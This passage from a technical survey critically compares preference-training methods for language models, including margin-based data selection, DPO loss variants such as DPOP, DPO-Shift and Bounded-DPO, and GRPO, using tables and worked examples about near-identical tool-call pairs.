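Qi and colleagues compute margins with a Llama 3 8B model that has already been through preference training, then use the selected pairs to train another model. The table shows length-corrected win rates for four datasets.

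| Dataset | All pairs | Random 10% | 10% with the smallest margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.8% | 16.6% | 17.9% |
| Skywork | 18.1% | 19.6% | 20.6% |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 18.7% | 18.6% | 19.9% |

Training on the selected tenth of the data matched or beat training on the full dataset every time. But a random tenth came within 1.3 points of the full dataset, and beat it on Skywork. So the result is mostly explained by the datasets containing more pairs than training requires, and selection added about 1 point.

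Qi and colleagues' explanation for that point is doubtful. They argue that pairs with small margins give large gradients because the weight $\sigma(-m)$ is larger. But those margins come from the model used to select the pairs, and the model they then train starts with the same weight on every pair.

Qi and colleagues also rank pairs by the signed margin, so the most negative come first. If the selecting model scores the rejected output higher in more than a tenth of all pairs, the selected tenth will contain only such pairs. That is likely, given how often reward models' rankings differ from annotators' labels. The method may therefore mostly find disputed labels, although they describe it as finding close calls.

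Selective DPO discards such disputed pairs. In the paper's examples of the easiest pairs, the rejected answer is baby talk full of giggling and the chosen one is plain, but in two of the hardest pairs, the chosen answer is gushing or long-winded and the rejected one is short and direct. A high loss may therefore mean that a pair contradicts the rest of the dataset rather than that it is subtle.

Gao and colleagues doubt that mislabelling is the main cause, because flipping the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs didn't help. But that test also reverses many correct labels. The pairs they examined had the right labels, but those pairs were near the 60% mark, so the hardest few per cent could still be largely mislabelled.

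Other teams have not reproduced the large gains from Selective DPO. When Pang and colleagues tested it on Llama 3 8B with a newer judge, its raw win rate was 30.4%, compared with 16.8% for DPO. After they corrected for length, the rates were almost equal, at 8.9% for Selective DPO and 9.4% for DPO. Longer answers would explain the gap in raw win rates, and Gao and colleagues themselves report that the method favours longer answers. When Qi and colleagues tested Selective DPO on UltraFeedback, it did worse than training on a random tenth of the data, though their description of the method differs from the original.

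The two approaches might be reconciled if stronger models can use harder pairs, because the better choice could then depend on the starting model. Qi and colleagues started from a model trained on a broader SFT mixture than Gao and colleagues' model. Finding out would require running both selections on the same model and data with everything else equal, which nobody has done.

Discarding difficult pairs can also reduce accuracy on precise tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Mistral 7B scored 40.7% after SFT, 30.4% after DPO and 14.5% after Selective DPO. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised the Selective DPO score to 28.6%. Gao and colleagues attribute the drop partly to answers in the wrong format and partly to the filter, which tends to remove mathematics pairs. In one of their examples near the cut-off, the chosen response gives the correct sum of two long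 numbers and the rejected response gives a wrong one. A slightly stricter filter would discard this pair even though its label is clearly correct.

### Giving near-tied pairs to supervised fine-tuning

Pang and colleagues propose MixDPO, which uses pairs with small score gaps for SFT instead of DPO. It sorts the dataset from the widest gap to the narrowest, applies DPO until the gap falls below 0.5, and then switches to SFT on the chosen responses of the remaining pairs. SFT doesn't train the model against the rejected responses, so the remaining pairs can't cause likelihood displacement through the DPO loss.

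The results for Llama 3 8B depend heavily on where the switch happens:

| Method | Pairs used for SFT | Length-corrected win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | – | 3.7% | 10.2% |
| DPO | none | 9.4% | 16.8% |
| MixDPO, gaps below 0.5 | 7,387 | 14.4% | 36.7% |
| MixDPO, gaps below 1 | 18,653 | 6.5% | 25.5% |
| MixDPO, gaps below 1.5 | 30,653 | 3.8% | 2.6% |

With the default threshold, MixDPO clearly beat DPO on this benchmark. On Arena-Hard, another test of open-ended answers, it scored 16.6% to DPO's 20.4%, which contradicts the abstract's claim of consistent improvement across three benchmarks.

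Another experiment makes the gain look fragile. Pang and colleagues swapped two tenths of the data, so that DPO used the pairs with the smallest gaps and SFT used those with the next-smallest. The length-corrected win rate dropped to 8.7%, slightly below plain DPO. They present this as evidence of robustness because the score is comparable to the baselines. But if such a small change removes the whole advantage, much of it may come from variation between training runs. The reported standard errors, about 1 point, reflect only the choice of test questions.

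Whether SFT on these responses helps depends on how good they are. SFT on all the chosen responses in UltraFeedback lowered the same Llama model's length-corrected win rate to 0.3%. When Pan and colleagues instead selected the best available response to each prompt, SFT raised their model's from 12.7% to 35.8%. If a strong model is trained on a near-tied pair of its own responses, the chosen one is unlikely to be much better than what it usually writes, so SFT would add little.

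### Filtering by the distance between responses

The CHES filter kept refusal rates from falling in the safety experiment by Razin and colleagues, but it didn't help on UltraFeedback. Pang and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B reached a length-corrected win rate of 9.4% after DPO on all the data, 8.1% when the filter kept 90% of it, and 6.2% when the filter kept half. Computing the scores took 50 minutes, longer than the 40 minutes of training.

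These results are compatible. In general chat, where displacement is more often benign, the filter has less damage to prevent and still costs data.

Filtering preference pairs by score gap is different from filtering them by similarity. Pang and colleagues used a separate text-embedding model to measure how similar the paired responses in UltraFeedback were, and pairs with wider score gaps tended to be more similar. They found this counterintuitive and suspected that the embedding model was at fault. If the measurement is right, pairs with nearly equal scores in that dataset are, if anything, less alike in content than the rest.

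Huang and Goyal combine quality and distance in one number, the distance-calibrated reward margin (DCRM):

$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r) - \tfrac12}{e + p + 1}$$

Here $r$ is the gap between the two responses' reward-model scores, $e$ is the number of token edits that turn one response into the other, and $p$ is the absolute difference between their log-probabilities under the reference model. The reasoning is that a model may learn any difference between the responses, including tone or layout, so they should differ as much as possible in quality and as little as possible in other ways.

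Across the training runs, a dataset's average DCRM correlated at 0.59 with the improvement on AlpacaEval, compared with 0.43 for the score gap alone. When the model had written the responses itself, picking the pair with the highest DCRM from an existing pool, instead of the pair with the widest score gap, raised Llama 3.2 1B from 22.8% to 24.8%. Llama 2 7B scored 22.4% with either method.

The quality term, $r$, matters most. Without it, the method picks the closest pairs regardless of quality, and Llama 2 7B reached only 14.8%. Without $e$, the model reached 24.0%, better than with the full formula, although its scores on the other benchmarks fell. Even the pairs with the highest DCRM differed by more than 300 token edits on average, so they were far from near-identical.

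### What these rules would do with two near-identical tool calls

All the selection rules above come from work on general chat data or broad mixtures, so how they would treat a pair like the two calls to `find_n_largest_numbers` has to be calculated. The main arguments against training on near-ties are that their labels are unreliable and that the two responses differ little in quality. Neither applies when only one call returns the right numbers.

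DCRM would strongly favour this pair. The calls are one token edit apart, and with probabilities of 0.97 and 0.02 for the two digits, their log-probabilities differ by about 3.9, so the denominator is 5.9. For a typical pair of Llama 2 responses, it is about 460. With the same reward gap, DCRM would be nearly 80 times higher for the tool calls. But a general reward model might give both calls almost the same reward, which would bring the numerator close to zero. Running the calls and checking the results would give a better value for $r$.

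Both margin-based selection rules would probably discard the pair of tool calls, although one rule keeps high margins and the other keeps low ones. As shown earlier, a short difference vector keeps a pair's margin close to 0 whatever else the model learns. In a mixed dataset where most margins are positive, a margin near 0 falls in the lower half, which Selective DPO removes. If more than a tenth of the margins are clearly negative, it also falls outside the lowest tenth, which Qi and colleagues keep. A developer who mixes tool calls with chat data should therefore rank the tool-call pairs separately from the chat pairs.

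## Changes to the loss function

Developers who can't change their preference pairs can still change the loss. DPO's loss can fall while the chosen response becomes less likely, it gives some pairs a very weak signal, and it treats every label as certain. Most variants address only one of these faults, so the choice of variant depends on which fault is affecting the run.

We can compare these changes using an earlier example, in which $\beta = 0.1$ and training has moved the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses to −2 and −6. DPO's loss is then 0.513, the same as it would be at +2 and −2.

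### Holding up the chosen response

DPO-Positive (DPOP), which Pal and colleagues proposed in *Smaug*, subtracts a penalty from the margin whenever the chosen response is less likely than it was under the reference model:

$$m_{\text{DPOP}} = m - \lambda\beta\max(0,\,-\rho_c)$$

In the example, with $\lambda = 5$, the penalty is 5 × 0.1 × 2 = 1. It lowers the margin from 0.4 to −0.6 and raises the loss from 0.513 to 1.037. The loss started at 0.693, so a fall in the probability of both outputs now increases the loss.

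While the penalty is active, the update follows $(1+\lambda)g_c - g_r$ instead of $g_c - g_r$. In the earlier two-parameter example, with gradients of $(1, 0)$ and $(1.5, 0.5)$, a DPO step changed the chosen log-probability by −0.5 and the rejected one by −1.0. A step with the penalty changes them by +4.5 and +6.5. The rejected log-probability also rises because the two gradients point in similar directions. If the weight stayed constant, nine DPO steps and one step with the penalty would return the chosen log-probability to its starting value and lower the rejected one by 2.5, widening the margin by 2.5. Ten DPO steps would widen it by 5. DPOP can therefore prevent the chosen log-probability from falling, but the margin grows more slowly.

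At the start of training, $\rho_c$ is 0, so the penalty is inactive. A near-identical pair therefore gets the same first update under DPOP as under DPO, and DPOP does nothing about cancellation.

The other common remedy is to add an SFT loss on the chosen response, with a weight $\alpha$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(m) - \alpha\log\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)$$

This term raises the probability of the chosen response throughout training, not only after that probability has fallen. When the two responses are nearly identical, it also trains the model on the tokens they share, whose gradients cancel under DPO.

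Cho and colleagues object that the SFT term dominates the DPO term. Under DPO, the coefficient of $g_c$ is $\beta\sigma(-m)$, which can't exceed 0.1 when $\beta = 0.1$. The SFT term adds $\alpha$ to this coefficient. With $\alpha = 1$, the SFT part is at least ten times as large as the DPO part, and it stays constant while the DPO part shrinks as $m$ grows.

Comparing coefficients can mislead, though, because they multiply gradients of very different sizes. At the decisive digit of the tool call, SFT's signal of 0.03 is still smaller than DPO's 0.05. The SFT term dominates at tokens the model is unsure of. (If an implementation averages the SFT loss over tokens, its effect on each token is smaller again.)

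To compare the methods, Cho and colleagues trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters for 100 epochs on 1% of UltraFeedback. DPO lowered the probabilities of both responses. The SFT term drove the probabilities of the chosen responses towards 1 and took the model far from its reference, while DPOP raised them modestly and kept the model close. In a toy problem with four prompts, however, DPOP stopped the chosen response's probability from falling but in one case left it almost unchanged. Cho and colleagues criticise DPOP for failing to raise the probabilities of chosen responses, but only the toy problem supports this, and their Qwen results contradict it.

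### Whether SFT and preference gradients conflict

In *LOOKALIKE*, Parikh, Scarlatos and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection, that the SFT and DPO gradients can conflict when the two losses are combined into one. They cite earlier work for this claim and don't measure the conflict themselves. To avoid this, they alternate between the two losses.

Their task suits the question because the outputs are short and exact. Given a school mathematics question and a description of a pupil's mistake, the model has to produce the wrong answer that the mistake leads to. In a second task, it has to describe the mistake behind a given wrong answer. They built preference pairs either from the teachers' answers and descriptions or from the model's failed attempts. The table shows the percentage of correct outputs, with answers scored by exact match and descriptions by a judge model.

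| Added to DPO | Answers, teachers' pairs | Answers, model's failures | Descriptions, teachers' pairs | Descriptions, model's failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.7 | 48.0 | 54.0 | 49.3 |
| DPOP penalty | 47.8 | 49.4 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| SFT term in the same loss | 49.1 | 49.6 | 52.4 | 49.7 |
| SFT in alternate epochs | 51.4 | 51.6 | 57.0 | 56.6 |

The alternating version worked best in every column, and DPOP barely helped. But the combined loss multiplied the SFT term by $\beta$, whereas the alternating version used the unscaled SFT loss for whole epochs. The improvement may come from more SFT rather than from separating the gradients.

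The conflict itself is easy to describe. SFT moves the parameters along $g_c$ and DPO moves them along $g_c - g_r$. These directions oppose each other when

$$\lVert g_c\rVert^2 - \langle g_c, g_r\rangle < 0$$

which is exactly the condition under which a DPO step lowers the chosen response. An SFT term that never conflicted with DPO would have no fall to prevent, so conflict is a poor reason for leaving it out.

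Parikh and colleagues also state that DPOP helps only on pairs with a large edit distance. That would be surprising, since Pal and colleagues designed it for pairs that differ by only a few edits.

Filtering the training data may help more than either addition to the loss. In their safety experiment, Razin and colleagues found that an SFT term stopped DPO from making the model refuse less often, but that removing the pairs whose two outputs had the most similar internal representations worked better.

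### What an SFT term leaves unprotected

An SFT term protects the text it trains on, but other abilities can still suffer. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (November 2026), Yuan trained Qwen3.5-4B on questions about company filings, using DPO with per-token averages, $\beta = 0.5$ and an SFT term with a weight of 0.5. In 171 of the 549 training pairs, the responses were nearly identical tool calls, with the same arguments but a randomly swapped tool name in the rejected call. In the other 378, the chosen response was a long analysis and the rejected one was a shortened version without its figures and dates.

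By the end of training, the average log-probability per token had risen by only 0.05 for the chosen responses and fallen by 14.2 for the rejected ones. There was therefore no likelihood displacement on the training pairs, and more than 96% of the margin came from suppressing rejected responses. Yuan calls the log-probability changes "rewards", though they don't include the factor $\beta$.

Training easily separated the near-identical pairs. Among the tool calls, the chosen responses changed by +0.14 per token and the rejected ones by −9.7. Pairs that share almost all their text can therefore still train, at least when a random tool name makes the mistake obvious.

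Yuan then tested three tasks with 160 items each, averaging over eight training runs:

| Task | Similar pairs in training | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting three fields from a filing | none | 97.5% | 97.0% |
| Writing a tool call | 171 | 98.8% | 95.2% |
| Assigning a query to one of five categories | none | 93.8% | 63.6% |

On the last task, the model began to invent category names, such as one that combined "total revenues" with a date. Invented names made up 20% of its answers when the margin reached 3, and 11% at the end of training, while wrong choices among the real categories kept increasing. Stopping early would have reduced the damage but not prevented it, since accuracy had already fallen by 8.6 points at a margin of 0.75.

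The smaller loss on tool calls came mostly from wrong company symbols. Of the 45 errors that training introduced across the eight runs, 35 were calls to the right tool with the wrong symbol. The symbol was among the arguments that both calls in each training pair shared, so DPO's contrast between the calls taught the model nothing about it.

The study can't show whether the preference loss or the SFT term caused the damage, because no run left out the SFT term. Also, most of the training pairs were about style. The margin depends on numerical precision too. It was about 7 in the compressed 4-bit model used for training but about 3 when Yuan attached the same trained weights to the uncompressed model. Still, the result shows that a model can lose other abilities even when its chosen reward on the training pairs stays flat.

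### Weakening the push on the rejected response

Instead of adding support for the chosen response, one can reduce the pressure on the rejected one. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply the rejected response's implicit reward by a factor $f$ slightly below 1:

$$m_{\text{shift}} = \beta\rho_c - f\beta\rho_r$$

The update then follows $g_c - f g_r$. With $f = 0.95$, the update for a near-identical pair keeps 95% of the push that separates the two digits and 5% of the upward push on the shared tokens, which would nearly cancel if $f$ were 1.

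Yang and colleagues prove that, to first order, the change in the chosen log-probability relative to a DPO step is proportional to $(1-f)\langle g_c, g_r\rangle$. A factor $f$ below 1 therefore helps when the two gradients have a positive inner product. With a Llama 3 8B model after SFT, the inner product was positive for 71.4% of pairs in the UltraFeedback test set. A similar formula shows that the margin usually grows more slowly.

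If training raises both log-ratios by the same amount $t$, DPO's margin doesn't change, but the margin with the factor $f$ changes by $(1-f)\beta t$. The loss therefore falls when both responses become more likely together if $f$ is below 1, and when both become less likely together if $f$ is above 1. When the team tried $f = 1.05$ on Llama 3 8B, the model soon produced unreadable text.

With $f = 0.95$, the trained model's perplexity on held-out chosen responses was 4.5, against 19.0 for the DPO model, a gain of about 1.4 in log-probability per token. This is strong evidence that the method reduces displacement, but the evidence that it improves answers is weaker. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations from 1 to 10, DPO scored 6.51 with Llama 3 8B and 6.88 with Qwen 2 7B. Of the 16 settings of $f$ that the team tried, 7 beat DPO on the first model and 3 on the second. The best scores were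 6.74 and 7.04, from different settings.

Bounded-DPO, the method that Cho and colleagues propose, puts a ceiling on what the rejected response can contribute. In the margin, it replaces the trained model's probability for the rejected response with a mixture of that probability and the reference model's. If $\gamma$ is the trained model's share of the mixture, the margin becomes

$$m_{\text{bounded}} = \beta\rho_c - \beta\log\big(\gamma e^{\rho_r} + 1 - \gamma\big)$$

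The second term adds at most $-\beta\log(1-\gamma)$ to the margin, however far the probability of the rejected response falls. This limit is 0.069 for $\beta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$. Any larger margin has to come from raising the probability of the chosen response. In the example with log-ratios of −2 and −6, the loss is 0.761, higher than at the start of training.

For the tool call, this ceiling makes the loss curve almost useless as a measure of progress. The correct call can gain at most 0.03, so the margin can't exceed about 0.072 and the loss can't fall below about 0.658. Training can still work, because the push on the faulty call starts at half its DPO strength and almost disappears only once that call is several hundred times less likely, when suppressing it further has no practical benefit.

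The paper also proves that the chosen response keeps at least a fraction $1-\gamma$ of its original probability if the loss never rises during training. The proof covers only a single pair. In a real dataset, the average loss can fall while the loss on some pairs rises, and the guarantee doesn't apply to those pairs.

The table compares scores on IFEval, a test of instruction following, and GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems. Each score comes from one training run.

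| Method | IFEval, Qwen2.5 0.5B | IFEval, Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K, Qwen2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 |
| DPOP | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0 |
| DPO with an SFT term | 26.0 | 73.5 | 26.9 |
| Bounded-DPO | 27.2 | 74.3 | 30.0 |

Bounded-DPO scored highest each time, but most of these differences could be noise. IFEval has only 541 instructions, so each score has a standard error of nearly 2 points.

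### Rejecting less when the responses are alike

Adaptive rejection, the translation method of Xu and colleagues, adjusts the push on the rejected response separately for each pair. It has no reference model, and its loss for one pair is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi_c - \tau\beta\log\pi_r\big) - \log\pi_c, \qquad \tau = \min\big(e^{\eta z} - 1,\; 1\big)$$

where $\pi_c$ and $\pi_r$ are the model's probabilities for the two translations, and $z$ is the absolute difference between their average log-probabilities per token. When the averages are close, $\tau$ is near 0 and the loss is little more than SFT on the chosen translation. With their setting of $\eta = 1.5$, the rejected translation gets its full weight once $z$ reaches 0.46.

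The earlier section on translation compared the method with DPO, but contrastive preference optimisation is a more precise comparison because it uses the same loss with $\tau$ fixed at 1. Adding the adaptive factor raised BLEU from 22.2 to 27.8 for translations from English and from 26.5 to 32.2 for translations into English. It also raised the XCOMET quality rating by 1.4 points in both directions. The factor therefore accounts for the recovery in wording and a modest gain in quality.

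Its weakness is the way it measures similarity. If the tool call has 40 tokens and the model gives the two digits probabilities of 0.97 and 0.02, $z$ is about 0.1 and $\tau$ is 0.16. If the model gives both digits the same probability, $\tau$ is close to 0 and the faulty call has almost no effect on the update, even though this is when the contrast would be most useful. Reducing the influence of the rejected output makes sense in translation, where most of a rejected sentence is usually good, but much less sense when a single wrong token ruins the output.

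### Matching the target to the strength of the preference

None of the changes so far takes account of how much better the chosen response is. IPO, the method of Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, replaces DPO's loss with a squared error, which Rho writes as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \Big(\rho_c - \rho_r - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, training stops when the log-ratios differ by 5, which changes the odds between the two responses by a factor of about 148. For the tool call, the odds rise from 48 to 1 to about 7,200 to 1, which is enough. The target also limits how far one unreliable label can push the model. If many raters label the same pair and a share $p$ of them prefer the first response, the average loss is lowest at $2p-1$ times the usual target, so contradictory labels partly cancel. If a pair has only one label, the target is the same whether the preference was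 slight or strong.

IPO doesn't prevent displacement. Log-ratios of −2 and −7 meet the target as well as +2 and −3 do.

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, instead subtract an amount that depends on the score gap $s$ between the responses:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(m - \Delta), \qquad \Delta = \alpha\log s$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the paper's usual setting, the weight on a pair at the start of training is $s/(1+s)$, which gives 0.8 for a score gap of 4, 0.5 for a gap of 1 (the same as in DPO) and 0.09 for a gap of 0.1. Pairs with nearly equal scores therefore have little influence at first. This is sensible if their labels are unreliable, but it would be a mistake for the two tool calls if a general judge model gave them almost the same score. The weights also depend on the scale of the scores, since multiplying every score by 10 makes every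 offset larger.

Amini and colleagues tested the offset on older models, GPT-2 Large, GPT-Neo and GPT-J, which date from 2019 to 2021. With 8,000 or 9,000 preference pairs, the offset nearly halved the toxicity of GPT-Neo's text, while DPO hardly changed it. DPO narrowed the difference with more data. In summarisation, the offset version won 48% to 62% of direct comparisons with DPO, depending on the sampling temperature. Each percentage is based on 100 prompts, so only the 62% is clearly different from an even split.

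Margin Adaptive DPO (October 2025) gives more weight to close pairs instead, as described earlier. For a pair whose reward gap is $h$ according to a separate reward model, Rho multiplies the DPO loss by

$$w = \frac{\sigma(c\,h)}{\sigma(h)}$$

where $c$ is above 1 for small gaps and below 1 for large ones. Averaged over both possible labels, this makes the target margin $c$ times the reward gap. With $c = 4$, a true gap of 0.2 becomes a target of 0.8.

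The weight depends on the sign of $h$ as well as its size. With $c = 4$, a pair gets a weight of 1.41 if the reward model scores the chosen response 0.5 higher than the rejected one, and 0.32 if it scores the chosen response 0.5 lower. The formula therefore also gives less weight to pairs whose labels conflict with the reward model's scores, but only up to a threshold. When the reward model scores the rejected response much higher, the weight returns to 1, because the formula would otherwise give those pairs enormous weights.

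This complicates the interpretation of the results, which are impressive. On a summarisation task with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the method's wins exceeded its losses by 31 to 35 percentage points against DPO and by 65 to 68 points against IPO. Against $\beta$-DPO, which adjusts $\beta$ for each batch, the lead was 2 to 11 points. Comparisons with the untrained model showed that most of the benefit came from the part of the formula that handles small gaps:

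| Method | Wins minus losses against the untrained model (points) |
|---|---|
| DPO | 42.0 to 44.9 |
| Lower weight for large gaps only | 48.3 to 52.4 |
| Changed weight for small gaps only | 80.0 to 83.0 |

Rho attributes the gain to the extra weight on subtle preferences. But the same part of the formula also reduces the influence of disputed labels, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Human preferences between summaries are noisy, so much of the gain could come from giving bad labels less weight.

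### Scoring each response separately

A loss can also judge the two responses independently. In KTO, each response has its own loss term, here with equal weights for good and bad responses:

$$1 - \sigma\big(\beta(\rho_c - z_0)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad 1 - \sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - \rho_r)\big)$$

The baseline $z_0$ is an estimate of how far the model has moved from its reference, measured by KL divergence.

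KTO uses separate loss terms for the preferred and rejected outputs, but the shared tokens still cancel at the start of training. The two terms together then move the parameters along $\tfrac{\beta}{4}(g_c - g_r)$, the same direction as DPO at half the strength. If the two outputs land in different batches, the probabilities of the shared tokens rise in one step and fall in another, which adds noise without much signal. Cui and colleagues switched to KTO when DPO failed on their tool calls. KTO may have trained better on those calls, but avoiding cancellation is unlikely to be the reason.

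In translation tests by Xu and colleagues, KTO alone scored below SFT. Adding an SFT term to the KTO loss brought its score for translations from English to 26.4 BLEU, about level with SFT's 26.5, but its translations into English still scored 2.9 BLEU points below SFT's.

Lin and Han (2026), in *Surgical Post-Training*, a paper from March 2026, give the most developed argument for separate scores. In creative writing it may be enough for one response to be better than another, but a mathematical solution is right or wrong. They therefore treat the implicit reward as the score of a classifier that labels each solution correct or incorrect:

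$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}} = -\log\sigma(\beta\rho_c) - \log\sigma(-\beta\rho_r)$$

In the running example, this loss is 1.236 when the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses are −2 and −6, and 1.196 when they are +2 and −2. Unlike DPO's loss, it is lower when the chosen response has gained probability. The difference is small, however, and the loss is still below its starting value of 1.386 when both responses have lost probability.

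A second version, BCO, subtracts a running average of all implicit rewards from each score. Lin and Han add it to keep the gradient from fading when rewards rise, and it did lead to higher chosen rewards. However, the subtraction again hides any fall in reward shared by the whole dataset. If the rewards in every pair moved to −2 and −6, the average would be −4, and subtracting it would give the same loss as +2 and −2.

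Their experiment is unusually relevant because they used the same edited solutions to train with every method. Qwen3-8B attempted mathematics problems, and Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected the failed solutions, changing as little as possible. The team kept about 4,000 pairs in which no more than 60% of the corrected solution was new, so the pairs range from nearly identical to fairly different.

| Training | Mathematics (six tests) | Connect Four | Instruction following |
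|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8 | 10.9 | 83.0 |
| SFT on corrected solutions | 50.5 | 14.1 | 80.0 |
| First term of the BCE loss only | 45.3 | 35.2 | 83.7 |
| DPO | 46.9 | 31.8 | 84.7 |
| BCE | 51.5 | 31.1 | 85.8 |
| BCO | 52.1 | 36.0 | 84.8 |

DPO did no harm here. It improved play on Connect Four positions, which the training data didn't cover, but did not change performance on mathematics. Late in the run, the probability of the chosen solutions stopped rising, while that of the rejected ones fell sharply. Training on the chosen solutions alone also raised the probability of the rejected ones, because the two share text.

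The losses that score each response separately raised mathematics scores by about 5 points, though BCO gained only 2.1 points on Llama 3.1 8B. These results come from one training run per method, on models of up to 8 billion parameters. Part of the explanation must lie later in training, since the BCE loss and DPO have the same gradient at the first step and diverge only as the two responses acquire different weights. In the running example, BCE gives the chosen response a weight of 0.55 and the rejected one 0.35, while DPO uses 0.40 for both.

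Lin and Han consider the cancellation of shared tokens an advantage because it limits the update to the steps that need correcting. Their data supports this view. With the same BCO loss and 2,000 pairs, training on corrected solutions gave a mathematics score of 49.0, while training on solutions Gemini wrote from scratch gave 44.1, which was below the untrained model's score. Similar responses can therefore be better training data than dissimilar ones, if the loss can use them.

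### Which fault each change addresses

The next table shows how much each loss has changed since the start of training for the two outcomes that have the same DPO loss. A negative number means the loss has fallen. The settings are the same as above, with $\alpha = 1$ for the SFT term and $z_0 = 0$ for KTO.

| Loss | Log-ratios −2 and −6 | Log-ratios +2 and −2 | Main fault addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
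| DPO | −0.180 | −0.180 | – |
| DPOP | +0.344 | −0.180 | displacement |
| DPO with an SFT term | +1.820 | −2.180 | displacement, untrained shared tokens |
| DPO-Shift | −0.168 | −0.176 | displacement |
| Bounded-DPO | +0.068 | −0.120 | displacement |
| BCE | −0.151 | −0.190 | displacement |
| KTO | −0.096 | −0.100 | displacement, weakly |
| IPO | −24 | −24 | uncertain labels |

Adaptive rejection also targets displacement, but its value depends on the model's raw probabilities. The offset and Margin Adaptive DPO treat both outcomes alike, as IPO does. The offset reduces the influence of uncertain labels. Margin Adaptive DPO strengthens the signal from close pairs and gives less weight to some disputed labels.

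These losses help least with weak signal. DPO's weight starts at 1/2 and a sigmoid can't exceed 1, so an offset inside the sigmoid can at most double a pair's first update. The weight in Margin Adaptive DPO also stays below 2 whenever the reward model agrees with the label. Cancellation can shrink a pair's gradient by a factor of 10 or more, and changing the weight or target can lengthen $g_c - g_r$ relative to the other pairs in the batch only as much as the weight allows. An SFT term adds a new gradient, but it is small at the decisive digit of the tool call.

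## Training on scored samples instead of pairs

A developer can also train without fixed pairs. The usual alternative is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning introduced with DeepSeekMath in 2024 and later used to train DeepSeek-R1. GRPO requires a score for each output, not just the ranking of two outputs that DPO uses.

### How GRPO turns scores into updates

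A training step has five parts:

1. The current model writes a group of outputs to the same prompt, often eight.
2. A program, a judge model or a reward model scores each output.
3. The trainer subtracts the group's mean score from each score.
4. It divides the results by the group's standard deviation, which gives each output's advantage.
5. It raises the log-probability of outputs with positive advantages and lowers that of the others, in proportion to the advantage. Every token in an output gets the same advantage.

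The advantage of output $i$ is $A_i = (r_i - \mu)/\sigma$, where $r_i$ is its score, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores.

Suppose a judge model scores four translations at 0.80, 0.81, 0.79 and 0.82. The last column shows what happens if the judge wrongly scores the first translation 0.83.

| Score | Score minus mean | Advantage | Advantage if the first score is 0.83 |
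|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | −0.005 | −0.45 | +1.18 |
| 0.81 | +0.005 | +0.45 | −0.17 |
| 0.79 | −0.015 | −1.34 | −1.52 |
| 0.82 | +0.015 | +1.34 | +0.51 |

The scores span only 0.03, but they produce the same advantages as scores of 0.5, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.7. GRPO therefore amplifies small differences in score, including those caused by the scorer's errors. A single error of 0.03 makes it promote a translation it should have discouraged, and discourage the second translation, whose score hasn't changed. If all the scores are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

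*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) gives an extreme case in which seven of eight outputs tie and the eighth scores higher. However small the gap, the advantages are the same as for one right answer among seven wrong ones.

*RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the noise in GRPO's gradient for a prompt has a lower bound that grows as the variance of the scores shrinks. GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the scores magnifies signal and noise equally, so it does no harm to a prompt trained alone. But in a batch, a group of outputs whose ranking is mostly scoring error gets about as much influence as a group with real differences.

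One remedy is to skip the division, as a variant called Dr. GRPO does. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, found that this helped when a learned reward model supplied the scores and made little difference when the scores were free of noise. But without the division, near-tied groups have little influence on training even when the scorer ranks their outputs correctly.

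Neither version removes the cancellation that weakens DPO on near-identical pairs. GRPO can enlarge a small score gap, but it can't make two nearly equal gradients more different. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that dividing by the standard deviation in a group of two keeps only the sign of the score difference. The advantages are then +1 and −1, and the update follows $g_c - g_r$, as in DPO. In larger groups the advantages still add up to zero, so the gradients of a shared opening cancel, though not exactly if the trainer averages over each output's tokens and the lengths differ.

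Training on groups of scored samples avoids the kind of saturation found in DPO. The advantages it computes depend on the scores, not on how far the model has moved from its reference, so the training signal lasts as long as the scores within groups differ.

### What fresh samples change

GRPO trains on outputs that the current model has just written, so it penalises the model's own mistakes. That should also weaken the squeezing effect, which is worst for outputs the model would rarely write. Online DPO also trains on fresh samples.

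The drawback is that a strong model rarely makes the mistake. If it gets the tool call right 97% of the time, 78% of groups of eight samples contain only correct calls and produce no update. A prepared pair always includes the wrong digit.

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry*, derive the general pattern for pass-or-fail scores. If a share $p$ of the $G$ outputs is correct, the absolute advantages add up to

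$$2G\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

GRPO's training signal is largest when half the sampled group is correct. Outputs that the model doesn't sample get no direct signal, so GRPO struggles to teach a correct answer that the model never writes, whereas a DPO pair can take its chosen response from another source.

The rest of the group also affects how GRPO treats any two outputs in it. Gaikwad (2025), in *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, proves this with a counterexample. Four outputs have rewards of 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and −0.2. If the group contains only the first two, their advantages are +1 and −1, a difference of 2. With all four in the group, the advantages of the first two are about +1.31 and +0.40, a difference of 0.91. (The paper rounds the standard deviation and gets 0.89.)

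Training discourages the second output in one group and encourages it in the other. In DPO, a pair's margin depends only on its own two responses, so no rewriting of the DPO loss can reproduce this behaviour. The proof shows that the objectives differ, but not which one produces better models.

### Comparisons with DPO

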